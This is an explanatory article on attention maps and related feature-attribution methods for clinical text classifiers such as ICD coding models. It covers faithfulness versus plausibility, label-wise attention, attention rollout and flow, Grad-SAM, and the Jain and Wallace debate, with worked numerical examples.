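# Attention Weights, LIME and SHAP as Explanations of Clinical Text Classifiers

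## Clinical text classifiers and what their users need explained

A clinical text classifier is a program that assigns a medical document to one or more categories from a fixed list. Hospitals use these programs to suggest billing codes for a patient's stay from the discharge summary, the report a doctor writes when the patient leaves. Organisations that index medical research use them to sort articles by study design, so that a physician can search for randomised trials alone. Many of these classifiers are transformers, a type of neural network, and a reader cannot tell from a transformer's millions of learned numbers why it put a document in one category and not another.

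People who have to answer for a classifier's result often want it explained. For medical coding, *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) names two such groups: the coding staff, who are less willing to accept an opaque system, and the outside authorities that assess it. The explanation is usually highlighted text. Attention maps, LIME and SHAP all score each word and colour the highest-scoring ones, but they compute the scores in quite different ways, and the colour doesn't show whether the classifier actually used the word.

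### From document to label

Software first splits the document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, the 2018 model from which many clinical classifiers descend, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, and its successor ModernBERT has 50,368 (Sounack, Davis and colleagues, 2025, *BioClinical ModernBERT*). If a drug name is not in the vocabulary, the software splits it into several tokens. Punctuation marks are also tokens, and an explanation method scores them like any others.

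Input length is also limited. BERT and the clinical models derived from it take at most 512 tokens at a time, and ModernBERT takes 8,192. The hospital documents that Beckh and colleagues analysed average about 2,000 words, so an older model has to process them in chunks or lose part of the text, which an explanation then cannot highlight.

Each token then becomes a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers (twelve in the common "base" size), and each layer updates every vector by mixing in information from other positions, in proportions set by the attention weights. After the last layer, the vector for "hypertension" also contains information about the surrounding words, which is how the model can tell "hypertension" from "no history of hypertension". Models that let every position use the text both before and after it are called encoders.

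An encoder first learns general language patterns by filling in hidden words in large collections of text. Developers then fine-tune it as a classifier by adding a small output layer, the classification head, and training on labeled documents. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) describes a typical procedure. It starts from four encoders, one of them pretrained on clinical notes, freezes the lower six of the twelve layers, and trains the upper six together with the head for at most ten passes through the data.

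What the head computes depends on the task. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, trained encoders on 399,737 documents from Epistemonikos, a database of medical evidence, to sort articles into five types: systematic review, broad synthesis, randomised trial, non-randomised trial and excluded. Every article has exactly one type, so this is a single-label task. The head takes one vector that stands for the whole document, the final vector of a special classification token, and computes a raw score $z_k$ for each type. A function called softmax turns the five scores into probabilities that sum to one:

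$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{m=1}^{5} e^{z_m}}$$

Raw scores of 4, 2, 1, 0 and 0 would give the first type a probability of about 0.82 and the second about 0.11. Because the probabilities sum to 1, a word can raise the top type's probability just by lowering another type's score, so a highlighted word may not be evidence *for* the label.

Medical coding is a multi-label task. The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and one discharge summary usually needs several. In the short specimen that Beckh and colleagues print, severe hypertension justifies code I10 and a history of smoking justifies F17. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, write the answer as a vector of zeros and ones with one place for every code, and ICD-10-CM, the edition in their more recent dataset, has over 70,000 codes. Here each code $j$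 gets a probability of its own,

$$p_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_j}}$$

and these probabilities need not sum to anything in particular. The system assigns every code whose probability clears a threshold, which developers tune on documents held out from training. An explanation must then be specific to a code. The words that justify I10 are not the words that justify F17, and a summary with eleven codes needs eleven separate highlightings.

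Large language models can do both kinds of task by writing the label out as text, but they have not replaced encoders for fixed lists of labels. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that fine-tuned encoders match or exceed their accuracy at a tenth to a hundredth of the running cost. On the full set of codes for one large hospital dataset, Wang and colleagues measured a micro-F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall, pooled over all codes) of 59.7 for the encoder PLM-ICD and 56.6 for their best language model, a small one with four billion parameters. Encoders may not keep this lead, since Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *From Documents to Spans*, trained an eight-billion-parameter language model that scores 57.2 to PLM-ICD's 54.8 on another benchmark. Their model also writes out the supporting phrase before each code. This phrase is generated as text,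 whereas a highlight is computed from the classifier's workings, but it is just as uncertain whether the phrase reflects the model's actual computation.

### Three families of feature attribution

Feature attribution methods give each input word a score for its influence on a prediction. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) sort the methods they tested on medical coding into three families.

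Attention-based methods reuse the attention weights that the transformer already computes. They combine the weights from one or more layers into a single score per token. This takes almost no extra computation, which partly explains why these methods are popular.

Gradient-based methods ask how much the output would move if a token's vector changed very slightly. That rate of change is the gradient, and the procedure that trains the network can also compute it. Input×Gradient, the simplest member of the family that Edin and colleagues tested, multiplies each token's vector $X_i$ element by element with the gradient of the output $f_j$ for code $j$, and takes the length of the result as the score:

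$$s_{ij} = \left\lVert X_i \odot \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial X_i} \right\rVert_2$$

A length is never negative, so this version shows how strongly a token matters but not in which direction.

Perturbation-based methods change the text and measure how the classifier's output changes. Suppose a classifier gives I10 a probability of 0.90 for a note that mentions severe hypertension. If masking "hypertension" lowers the probability to 0.35, and masking "severe" instead lowers it to 0.88, the two words score 0.55 and 0.02. Masking one token at a time is called occlusion. LIME and SHAP mask many words at once, in many combinations, and use the changed outputs to estimate a score for each word. These methods need only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so they also work on a commercial product whose internals are secret. However, they have to run the classifier many times, which takes a lot of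 computation on a 2,000-word document.

Each of these scores concerns one prediction on one document. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, calls such explanations local. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all its documents. Local explanations can be combined into a rough global one. For example, *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) describes averaging SHAP scores over a whole dataset.

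Attention has long been treated as special among the three methods because its weights are part of the model. Bilal and colleagues still call them "built-in explanations", and Carvallo and colleagues give direct interpretability through attention weights as one reason for choosing encoders. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) had warned against this assumption in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They argued that calling a component inherently interpretable is a claim that needs the same testing as any other explanation.

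### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg's paper is also the usual reference for the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, which is central to most of this subject. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extremes. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but it would convince nobody because it would be impossible to follow. A list of the words doctors say they would go by, presented as the model's reasons, would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

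*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) examines a classifier that decides whether a chest X-ray report contains a finding. In the training data, abnormal reports name the disease, while normal ones often state only that the examination showed no issues. The phrase "chest examination" therefore became a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label without being a valid reason for it. The classifier answered "no finding" for a sentence stating that both the chest examination and the radiograph found signs of disease. The effect across the whole dataset was modest. Adding the phrase to every report raised recall for "no finding" by 2.1% and lowered recall for "finding" by 2.2%.

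Suppose this classifier receives the report "Chest examination performed. Lungs clear, no effusion" and correctly answers "no finding", but the first two words were decisive. Highlighting "lungs clear" would be a plausible explanation that satisfied any radiologist, but it would be unfaithful. Highlighting "chest examination" would be faithful, but it would look like a malfunction to the same radiologist.

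The radiologist cannot safely conclude from the odd highlight that something is wrong with the classifier. Lyu and colleagues point out that an implausible explanation may mean either that the model does not reason as people do, or that it does and the explanation misrepresents its reasoning. Examining the highlight more closely will not show which is true. Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of any test of faithfulness, because people who could see whether an explanation matched the model would not have needed the explanation.

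Human judgement is the right yardstick for plausibility, but researchers often use an easier substitute. Edin and colleagues measure how much the highlighted tokens overlap with evidence spans, the stretches of text that professional coders marked as justifying a code. This measure is serviceable but a little crude. Beckh and colleagues found evidence spans that would persuade no one on their own, such as "in the distant past" for a history of smoking. And when a summary mentions hypertension several times, the coder may have marked only one mention, so a method that highlights another gets a lower score even though that mention is also good evidence.

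Both properties are matters of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so some loss is certain, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or even for a given kind of input, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

### Two jobs under the name of audit

Auditing a clinical classifier can mean checking the label it gave a single document or checking the classifier itself. The same highlighted text is often used for both, although the two tasks require different things from it.

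A coder reviewing a suggested code needs to be shown the text that supports it. Edin and colleagues describe coders reading thousands of words, choosing from more than 140,000 codes, and searching manually for the supporting passage even when software proposes a code. In the documents that Beckh and colleagues studied, the evidence for a code is on average about two tokens long. Once the coder sees "severe hypertension", she can confirm I10 from the text and her own training, and the bill is the same whether the classifier relied on those words or on the list of drugs two lines further down. Beckh and colleagues partly account for this in their scoring. They count a highlight as a near match if it catches at least one token of every marked span and any tokens that miss lie within a window of ten tokens, on the assumption that directing the coder to the right passage is often enough.

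*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that, for a single isolated decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets a person verify the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an extreme case in which a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do better at their task because the nicer-looking highlights go with the correct answers, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model decides.

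A plausible explanation can help a user check a label, but only if the highlighted words are real and sufficient evidence for it. Fok and Weld contrast a factual question, which one sentence from a trusted source can answer, with the verdict of a film review, where a few phrases of praise may precede a negative conclusion. Clinical tasks include both kinds. "Patients were randomly assigned" is almost enough to confirm the study type of an article, whereas a diagnosis that rests on several scattered remarks cannot be confirmed from any one of them. Highlights for the suggested codes also don't help users find a code that the system missed. When the label is wrong, a persuasive highlight does harm. Edin and colleagues observe that if a model has erred or relied on irrelevant features, an explanation can look plausible only if it does not reflect what the model did.

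Developers, hospitals considering a purchase, and regulators have a different task, which is to find out whether the classifier relies on the wrong words. They therefore reverse the order of the questions, asking first which words moved the output and then whether those words are a good reason for it. If a method highlighted "lungs clear" in the X-ray report when the classifier had relied on other words, a flawed classifier would pass. For this purpose, a convincing but unfaithful highlight is worse than none, because it leads people to stop investigating.

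*Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) describes a blunter alternative to highlights for classifiers that detect anxiety in social-media posts: delete the keywords and score the models again. The score of MentalBERT, an encoder pretrained on mental-health forums, fell from 0.831 to 0.702. The drop suggests heavy reliance on a few giveaway words, although deletion also damages the text. A small language model in the same comparison got worse on every class, not just anxiety, which suggests that part of its loss came from the damage.

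In practice people move from one job to the other without noticing. *ExSum* (2022) argues that users invariably draw general conclusions from explanations of single cases. Someone who sees a medical image model's highlight on a watermark concludes that the model looks for watermarks in every image that has one. People draw reassuring conclusions just as easily. A coder who has checked forty codes, each with a sensible phrase highlighted beside it, will probably believe that the classifier reads records much as she does. If the highlights were chosen to please coders, those forty cases gave her no grounds for that belief.

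## How an attention map is made

One prediction can involve tens of millions of attention weights, but an attention map has a single score per word. Reducing the weights to these scores requires several choices, which authors do not always report.

### Self-attention

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer as a translation model built around one operation, self-attention. Let $H$ be a matrix that holds the current vectors of all $N$ tokens, one per row. A layer multiplies $H$ by three learned matrices, which gives every token three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Stacked into matrices, these are $Q$, $K$ and $V$. Queries and keys serve to compare positions with each other, and values carry the content that the layer will mix. The whole operation is

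$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^\top$ contains one number for every pair of positions, which is large when the query of one position points in the same direction as the key of the other. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a query vector (64 in the original model), keeps these numbers moderate. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this scaling, softmax would reach a range where its gradients are too small for training to work well. Softmax then turns each row into non-negative weights that sum to one. These weights form the attention matrix $A$, where $A_{ti}$ is the weight that position $t$ puts on position $i$. Multiplying $A$ by $V$ gives each position a weighted average of all the value vectors.

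Suppose a note contains the words "no known hypertension", and the query of "hypertension" scores 2 against the key of "no", 0 against "known" and 1 against itself. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The output for "hypertension" is the weighted average of the three words' value vectors, with about two thirds of the weight on the vector of "no". An attention map shows the weights but not the value vectors.

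Each layer runs this operation several times in parallel. Each parallel copy is called an attention head and has its own three learned matrices. These heads are unrelated to the classification head at the end of the model. The layer joins their outputs, multiplies them by another matrix and adds the result to its input vectors. This addition, called a residual connection, lets each position keep much of its old content. A small feed-forward network with its own residual connection then processes each position separately, and the next layer takes the updated vectors as input.

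BERT-base has twelve layers with twelve heads each, which makes 144 attention matrices. For an input of 512 tokens, these matrices contain about 38 million attention weights.

### From 144 matrices to one score per word

The final layer is a common choice because it is closest to the output. By that depth, however, the vector at each position contains a lot of information from other positions. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how much the choice of layer matters in a small six-layer encoder trained to predict whether a sentence's missing verb should be singular or plural. They compared the classification token's attention weights with occlusion scores, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods rank the words identically and near 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The average correlation over 2,000 sentences was 0.69 for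 the first layer, −0.11 for the third and 0.29 for the sixth. The correlations varied widely between sentences, and predicting verb number is very different from classifying discharge summaries, but maps from the first and last layers would clearly have highlighted different words.

Heads differ as much as layers do. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined all 144 of BERT's heads on Wikipedia passages. Four heads put more than half their weight on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one. One head in the eighth layer linked direct objects to their verbs with 87% accuracy without being trained to do so. Other heads, mostly in the lower layers, spread their weight so widely that no word received more than about a tenth.

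Most maps show the average of a layer's heads, which can hide a specialised head. If one head puts a weight of 0.90 on "hypertension" and the other eleven put 0.01 on it, the average is 0.08. Using a single head avoids this but requires a criterion for choosing it. Someone who looks through 144 heads until one highlights sensible words has selected for plausibility, so the map will look like a better explanation than it is.

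A single matrix still has $N$ rows, one for each position. Map makers usually use the row of the classification token, since the classifier computes its output from that token's final vector. This row can spread its weight over many tokens rather than single out a few. In the last layer of BERT before fine-tuning, Clark and colleagues measured its entropy as 3.89 nats, equivalent to weight spread evenly over about 49 tokens, in passages of at most 128. Averaging all the rows instead gives the average weight that each token receives from the whole document.

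The scores belong to tokens, so they have to be combined to show a score for each word. This matters more in medicine than in ordinary prose. Huang, Tsai and Chen (2022), in *PLM-ICD*, counted between 1.35 and 1.60 tokens per word in hospital text, with the lower figure for a vocabulary built from biomedical writing. Clark and colleagues add up the weights that a word's tokens receive and average the weights they give out, so that every row still sums to one. Other rules can change the ranking. If a drug name consists of three tokens with weights of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03, and an ordinary word next to it has a weight of 0.06, adding the token weights gives the drug name 0.10 and ranks it first, while averaging them gives it 0.03 and ranks it second.

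Hou and Wang (2025) used a fairly typical method for clinical text in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*. Their classifier, a fine-tuned version of the medical encoder UmlsBERT, predicts from an intensive-care admission note whether the patient will die in hospital. They took the attention weights of the classification token, merged the word pieces back into words and coloured the top 30% of words, with a stronger colour for a larger weight. The threshold is another choice, and it means that a 500-word note gets about 150 coloured words whether the classifier relied on three words or all 500. Carvallo and colleagues averaged the heads of the final layer for the map they showed to medical experts, but they do not state which row they read or how they merged the pieces.

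### Label-wise attention

All these methods produce one map per document, whatever the label, because the classification head computes every label's score from the same vector after the attention layers have finished. Carvallo and colleagues' classifier sorts articles by study type, and an article's map for "systematic review" would be identical to its map for "randomised trial". This is awkward when a document has one label, and it makes the map nearly useless in medical coding, where a summary needs many codes and each has its own evidence.

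Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, gave every code an attention row of its own. Their model, CAML, is a convolutional network and not a transformer: it computes a vector $h_i$ for each position from a short window of neighbouring words. For each code $j$ the model also learns a vector $u_j$, and it compares this vector with every position in the document:

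$$a_{ji} = \frac{e^{u_j \cdot h_i}}{\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{u_j \cdot h_n}}, \qquad v_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{ji}\,h_i$$

The weights $a_{ji}$ sum to one over the document, and $v_j$ summarizes the document for code $j$ alone. Finally, the model computes the code's probability from $v_j$, using prediction weights that are also specific to that code. Mullenbach and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The records contain 8,921 different codes, so CAML computes that many document vectors and attention maps for every discharge summary.

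The explanation taken from each map was the four-word phrase with the highest weight, printed with five words on either side. For code 442.84, an aneurysm of a visceral artery, it included the words "right hepatic artery branch pseudoaneurysm".

PLM-ICD combines label-wise attention with a transformer. Huang and colleagues split each summary into segments of 128 tokens, run the encoder on each one separately and join the vectors into one sequence of up to 3,072. Label-wise attention then covers the whole sequence, much as in CAML but with an extra transformation of the vectors before the comparison. The encoder's own attention never crosses a segment boundary, so for a long summary only the label-wise layer gives a single set of weights over the full text.

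The separate rows also make the model much more accurate. When Huang and colleagues removed them and instead classified from the classification token, averaged over segments, micro-F1 on the full set of codes fell from 59.8 to 48.0. A single vector apparently cannot hold enough information for thousands of separate decisions. An ordinary BERT with the same averaging scored 6 points lower than an older label-wise model on the 50 most frequent codes and almost 17 points lower on the full set.

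Edin and colleagues found that PLM-ICD occasionally crashed during training, and they replaced its label-wise layer with standard cross-attention. In self-attention the queries, keys and values all come from the same text. In cross-attention the queries come from somewhere else, which in Vaswani and colleagues' translation model was the sentence under construction. In the modified model, PLM-CA, they are learned vectors $C_j$, one for each code:

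$$A_j = \text{softmax}(C_j K^\top)$$

The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the encoder's output, and the model computes the probability of code $j$ from the mixture $A_jV$. The row $A_j$ is the usual attention map for that code. PLM-CA trained more stably and scored slightly higher, with a micro-F1 of 60.0 against 59.5. According to Edin and colleagues, most studies of explainable medical coding use attention weights as their explanation without comparing them to any other method.

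A label-wise map is specific to its code because that one row weights everything the model uses from the document to score the code. In the specimen summary with severe hypertension and a history of smoking, the row for I10 can peak at "hypertension" while the row for F17 peaks at "smoking". Codes that the model rejects also have rows whose weights sum to one. The row for pneumonia may put most of its weight on "no sign of pneumonia" while the code's probability is close to zero. A peak shows which text the model drew on most for its decision, and that text may have counted against the code.

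### Attention rollout and attention flow

A code's row contains a weight for each position in the encoder's output. Highlighting the words at those positions assumes that each vector still represents its original word. Edin and colleagues point out that a vector may represent a different token, or several at once. Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways of tracing attention back through all the layers to the input.

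The first, attention rollout, treats each weight as the share of content that passes from one position to another. It starts by averaging the heads of each layer. Then it averages the layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere and stands for the residual connection:

$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,A^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I$$

Finally it multiplies the matrices of all the layers, with later layers on the left. A model with two tokens and two layers is small enough to do by hand. Let the attention matrices be

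$$A^{(1)} = \begin{bmatrix}0.6 & 0.4\\ 0.2 & 0.8\end{bmatrix}, \qquad A^{(2)} = \begin{bmatrix}0.2 & 0.8\\ 0.4 & 0.6\end{bmatrix}$$

Averaging each with the identity matrix gives

$$\hat{A}^{(1)} = \begin{bmatrix}0.8 & 0.2\\ 0.1 & 0.9\end{bmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(2)} = \begin{bmatrix}0.6 & 0.4\\ 0.2 & 0.8\end{bmatrix}$$

and the product is

$$\hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)} = \begin{bmatrix}0.52 & 0.48\\ 0.24 & 0.76\end{bmatrix}$$

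Suppose the classifier reads the first position, so the first row is the map. The last layer alone gives [0.2, 0.8], which makes the second token look four times as important as the first. Rollout gives [0.52, 0.48], which makes the first token look slightly more important.

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) interprets the matrix product as a sum over paths through the network. Here, two paths add up to 0.52. Content from the first token can stay at the first position in both layers, which contributes 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. It can also move to the second position in layer 1 and return in layer 2, which contributes 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04.

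The reversal in this example depends on adding the identity matrix. Without it, multiplying the original matrices gives a first row of [0.28, 0.72], and the second token stays well ahead. Rollout weights attention and the residual connection equally because the layer adds the two terms, but the terms need not be the same size. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because of the many simplifying assumptions.

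Their second method, attention flow, uses the same adjusted matrices but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. An input token's score is the most that can flow between it and the output position without exceeding any pipe's capacity. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the first token's two paths carry 0.6 and 0.1, so its score is 0.7. The second token's paths carry 0.2 and 0.4, so its score is 0.6. The scores do not sum to one because the algorithm solves a separate problem for each token. In deeper networks, several paths can share a pipe, and a maximum-flow algorithm must then divide the pipe's capacity among them to maximize the total flow.

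On the verb task, rollout (correlation 0.71) and flow (0.70) agreed with occlusion far better than the last layer's raw attention did (0.29). This advantage nearly disappeared in a small BERT variant trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. For that model, Abnar and Zuidema compared the maps with gradient scores, and none of the three correlations in the final layer exceeded 0.14.

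Flow is also slow to compute. The bound on its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling the length of a document multiplies the bound by sixteen, compared with four for rollout. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments for this reason. Flow still has theoretical appeal because its scores are Shapley values, the quantity on which SHAP is based, as Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) recount in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*.

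For medical coding, Edin and colleagues multiplied a code's cross-attention row by the encoder's rollout matrix. This traces the code's weights back to the input tokens and keeps the map specific to that code, but the method did poorly in their tests.

### Gradient-weighted attention

In an ordinary classifier without label-wise attention, rollout and flow still give the same map for every label. Gradients can make the map specific to a label, using the derivative of that label's raw score $z$ with respect to each attention weight. A large weight hardly affects the score if its derivative is near zero, and lowers it if the derivative is negative.

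Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, multiply each attention weight by its derivative, replace negative derivatives with zero, and average over all $L$ layers, $M$ heads and $N$ positions. The score of token $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{LMN}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{N} A^{(\ell,m)}_{ti}\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\partial z}{\partial A^{(\ell,m)}_{ti}}\right)$$

A token scores high if other positions put a lot of weight on it and more weight would raise the label's score. The method excludes the classification token, separators and padding from the ranking because they are useless to a reader as explanations.

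Setting negative derivatives to zero changes the results substantially. Barkan and colleagues observed that many attention weights in BERT are close to zero and have negative derivatives, and that together these can cancel the few entries that matter. They tested the effect by classifying film reviews using only the 30% of tokens that each method scored highest. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.957 with the full text, 0.949 with Grad-SAM's selection, 0.837 with a selection by attention alone, and 0.743 when negative derivatives were kept. A method that uses only the classification token's attention reached 0.941, so choosing a good row of the attention map worked nearly as well here as using gradients.

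Because of the zeroing, Grad-SAM shows only evidence for a prediction. A phrase that lowers the pneumonia score, such as "lungs clear", gets little or no colour on the pneumonia map, although someone checking a doubtful prediction might want to see it.

Other methods combine the same quantities differently. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* replaces the raw attention weights with relevance scores, computed by passing the output score backwards through the network and dividing it up at each layer. It then combines these scores with gradients and follows them through the layers, removing negative contributions. Eggen and colleagues derive several maps from Grad-SAM's products of weights and derivatives. One uses only the classification token's row, and another uses the weights that ordinary tokens put on each other.

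For medical coding, Edin and colleagues introduced AttInGrad, which multiplies a token's attention weight for a code by its Input×Gradient score for the same code. They had noticed that both methods were often unreliable but seldom failed on the same tokens. A token needs a high score from both to rank near the top, so a token that only one method wrongly scores highly tends to rank lower. AttInGrad takes the gradient with respect to the token's input vector, not its attention weight, so one factor is tied to the model's input and the other to a layer near its output.

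### One prediction, several maps

The recipes can give very different results for the two-token model. Suppose the label's score has derivatives of 3 and −1 with respect to the two weights in the first row of the last layer. Applying Grad-SAM's product to that row alone gives 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the first token and zero for the second.

| Recipe for the first position | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
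| First layer | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Last layer | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Average of both layers | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Attention rollout | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Attention flow | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Last layer times positive gradient | 0.60 | 0.00 |

All six rows describe the same prediction by the same model, but they differ on which token matters more. A single prediction therefore has many possible attention maps. BERT-base has twelve layers with twelve heads each, so choosing one layer, and either one head or the average of all twelve, gives 156 possible maps. Choosing between the classification token's row and the average of all rows doubles that to 312, and choosing whether to merge word pieces by sum, average or maximum triples it to 936. Rollout, flow and gradients add further options.

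## The dispute over whether attention explains predictions

The dispute over attention began with models that have only one attention map per prediction, whereas a transformer has hundreds of possible maps. The classifiers that researchers argued about in 2019 were mostly recurrent networks, which process a text token by token and update a running memory. A single attention layer on top weighted the results, and researchers presented its weights as the explanation. They didn't have to choose a layer, head or row, so the question was whether this one map shows why the model made its decision.

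Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention largely does not explain a model's predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*. Both papers included hospital discharge summaries in their test data, so the dispute has involved results on clinical text from the start.

### The model in dispute

Jain and Wallace's main model is a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. It turns the $T$ tokens of a document into vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$. The attention layer gives each position a weight $\alpha_t$, and the output layer, with learned parameters $\theta$, computes a probability from the weighted average:

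$$\hat{y} = \sigma\!\left(\theta \cdot \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t\right) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t s_t\right), \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $s_t$ is the raw score that position $t$ would produce if it had all the weight. The second form shows why attention is open to challenge as an explanation. The weights affect the prediction only through the weighted average of the $s_t$, and a long document has thousands of weights, so many different sets of weights can produce the same average.

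How far the weights can move without changing the output depends on the scores $s_t$. If "diabetes" and "insulin" both have a score of 3 and all other words have −2, weight can move from "diabetes" to "insulin" but not to "the". But the LSTM may have copied information about the diagnosis into the vectors of neighbouring words, which could give "the" a score of 3 as well. All the weight could then move to "the", and the map would highlight it for the same prediction.

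Jain and Wallace expected attention weights that explain a prediction to agree with other measures of a word's importance, and they expected different weights to lead to a different prediction. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Two of the classification tasks used MIMIC-III summaries. In the diabetes task, the model predicts whether a summary carries the code for diabetes. In the anemia task, every patient has anemia, and the model classifies it as acute or chronic. The summaries average 1,858 tokens in the diabetes task and 2,188 in the anemia task, and the LSTM reached F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.92, respectively.

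### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out scores

Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, a form of occlusion that deletes one word at a time. They held the attention weights fixed while computing the gradients. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of word pairs in a document that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite order. A $\tau$ of 0.4 means the methods agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

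| Class | Attention and gradients | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradients, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes code absent | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Diabetes code present | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Acute anemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Chronic anemia | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

The clinical correlations are about as high as those for film reviews (0.37 with gradients) and well above those for newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey (0.08 and 0.13). They are statistically significant in every summary, mostly because the documents are long. The last column comes from a simpler model that processes each word without its neighbours. Agreement is much higher for that model, so Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM causes the weaker agreement, since its vectors may contain information from the whole text.

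On long documents, Kendall's $\tau$ can be low even if both methods rank the same five words highest. A summary of 1,858 tokens contains about 1.7 million pairs, most of them pairs of words unrelated to diabetes, and disagreement about the order of these pairs lowers $\tau$. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but doubt that it explains their result, because the same noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, and those two agreed with each other considerably better on every dataset but one. They leave open the possibility that attention agrees with the other measures on the top few words.

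Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of Jain and Wallace's work convincing, but later researchers questioned its use of agreement between methods as a test. *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022), a survey of the dispute by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, describes how Neely and colleagues compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients and two variants of SHAP, among other methods. The methods agreed only slightly with one another, so Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement should not be used as a test at all. Jain and Wallace themselves had said that gradients are not ground truth. A low correlation therefore shows that attention and gradients cannot both rank the words correctly, but it does not show which of them is wrong.

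### Shuffled weights and searched-for weights

For the next test, Jain and Wallace left the LSTM's vectors as they were and changed only the weights. They shuffled the weights of each document at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They measured this change as total variation distance, where $\hat{y}_{1i}$ and $\hat{y}_{2i}$ are the probabilities of class $i$ before and after:

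$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i} \left|\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}\right|$$

With two classes, this is the change in probability. In many documents the probability hardly changed, even when one word had originally held a large share of the weight. In one negative film review, the map highlighted "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time". Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

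Jain and Wallace then searched for the most different weights that would still give the same prediction. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each set with the average of the two, $\bar{\alpha}$:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \frac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}[\alpha_1 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}] + \frac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}[\alpha_2 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}], \qquad \text{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

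The divergence is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, when no word has weight in both sets. Swapping the first two of three weights, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, gives a divergence of 0.31. An optimizer maximized the divergence for each document while keeping the classifier's output within 0.01 of the original. In many documents, the divergence came close to its maximum. For the film review, the optimizer found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same prediction. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both have been responsible, so a map that highlights either one misleads its reader.

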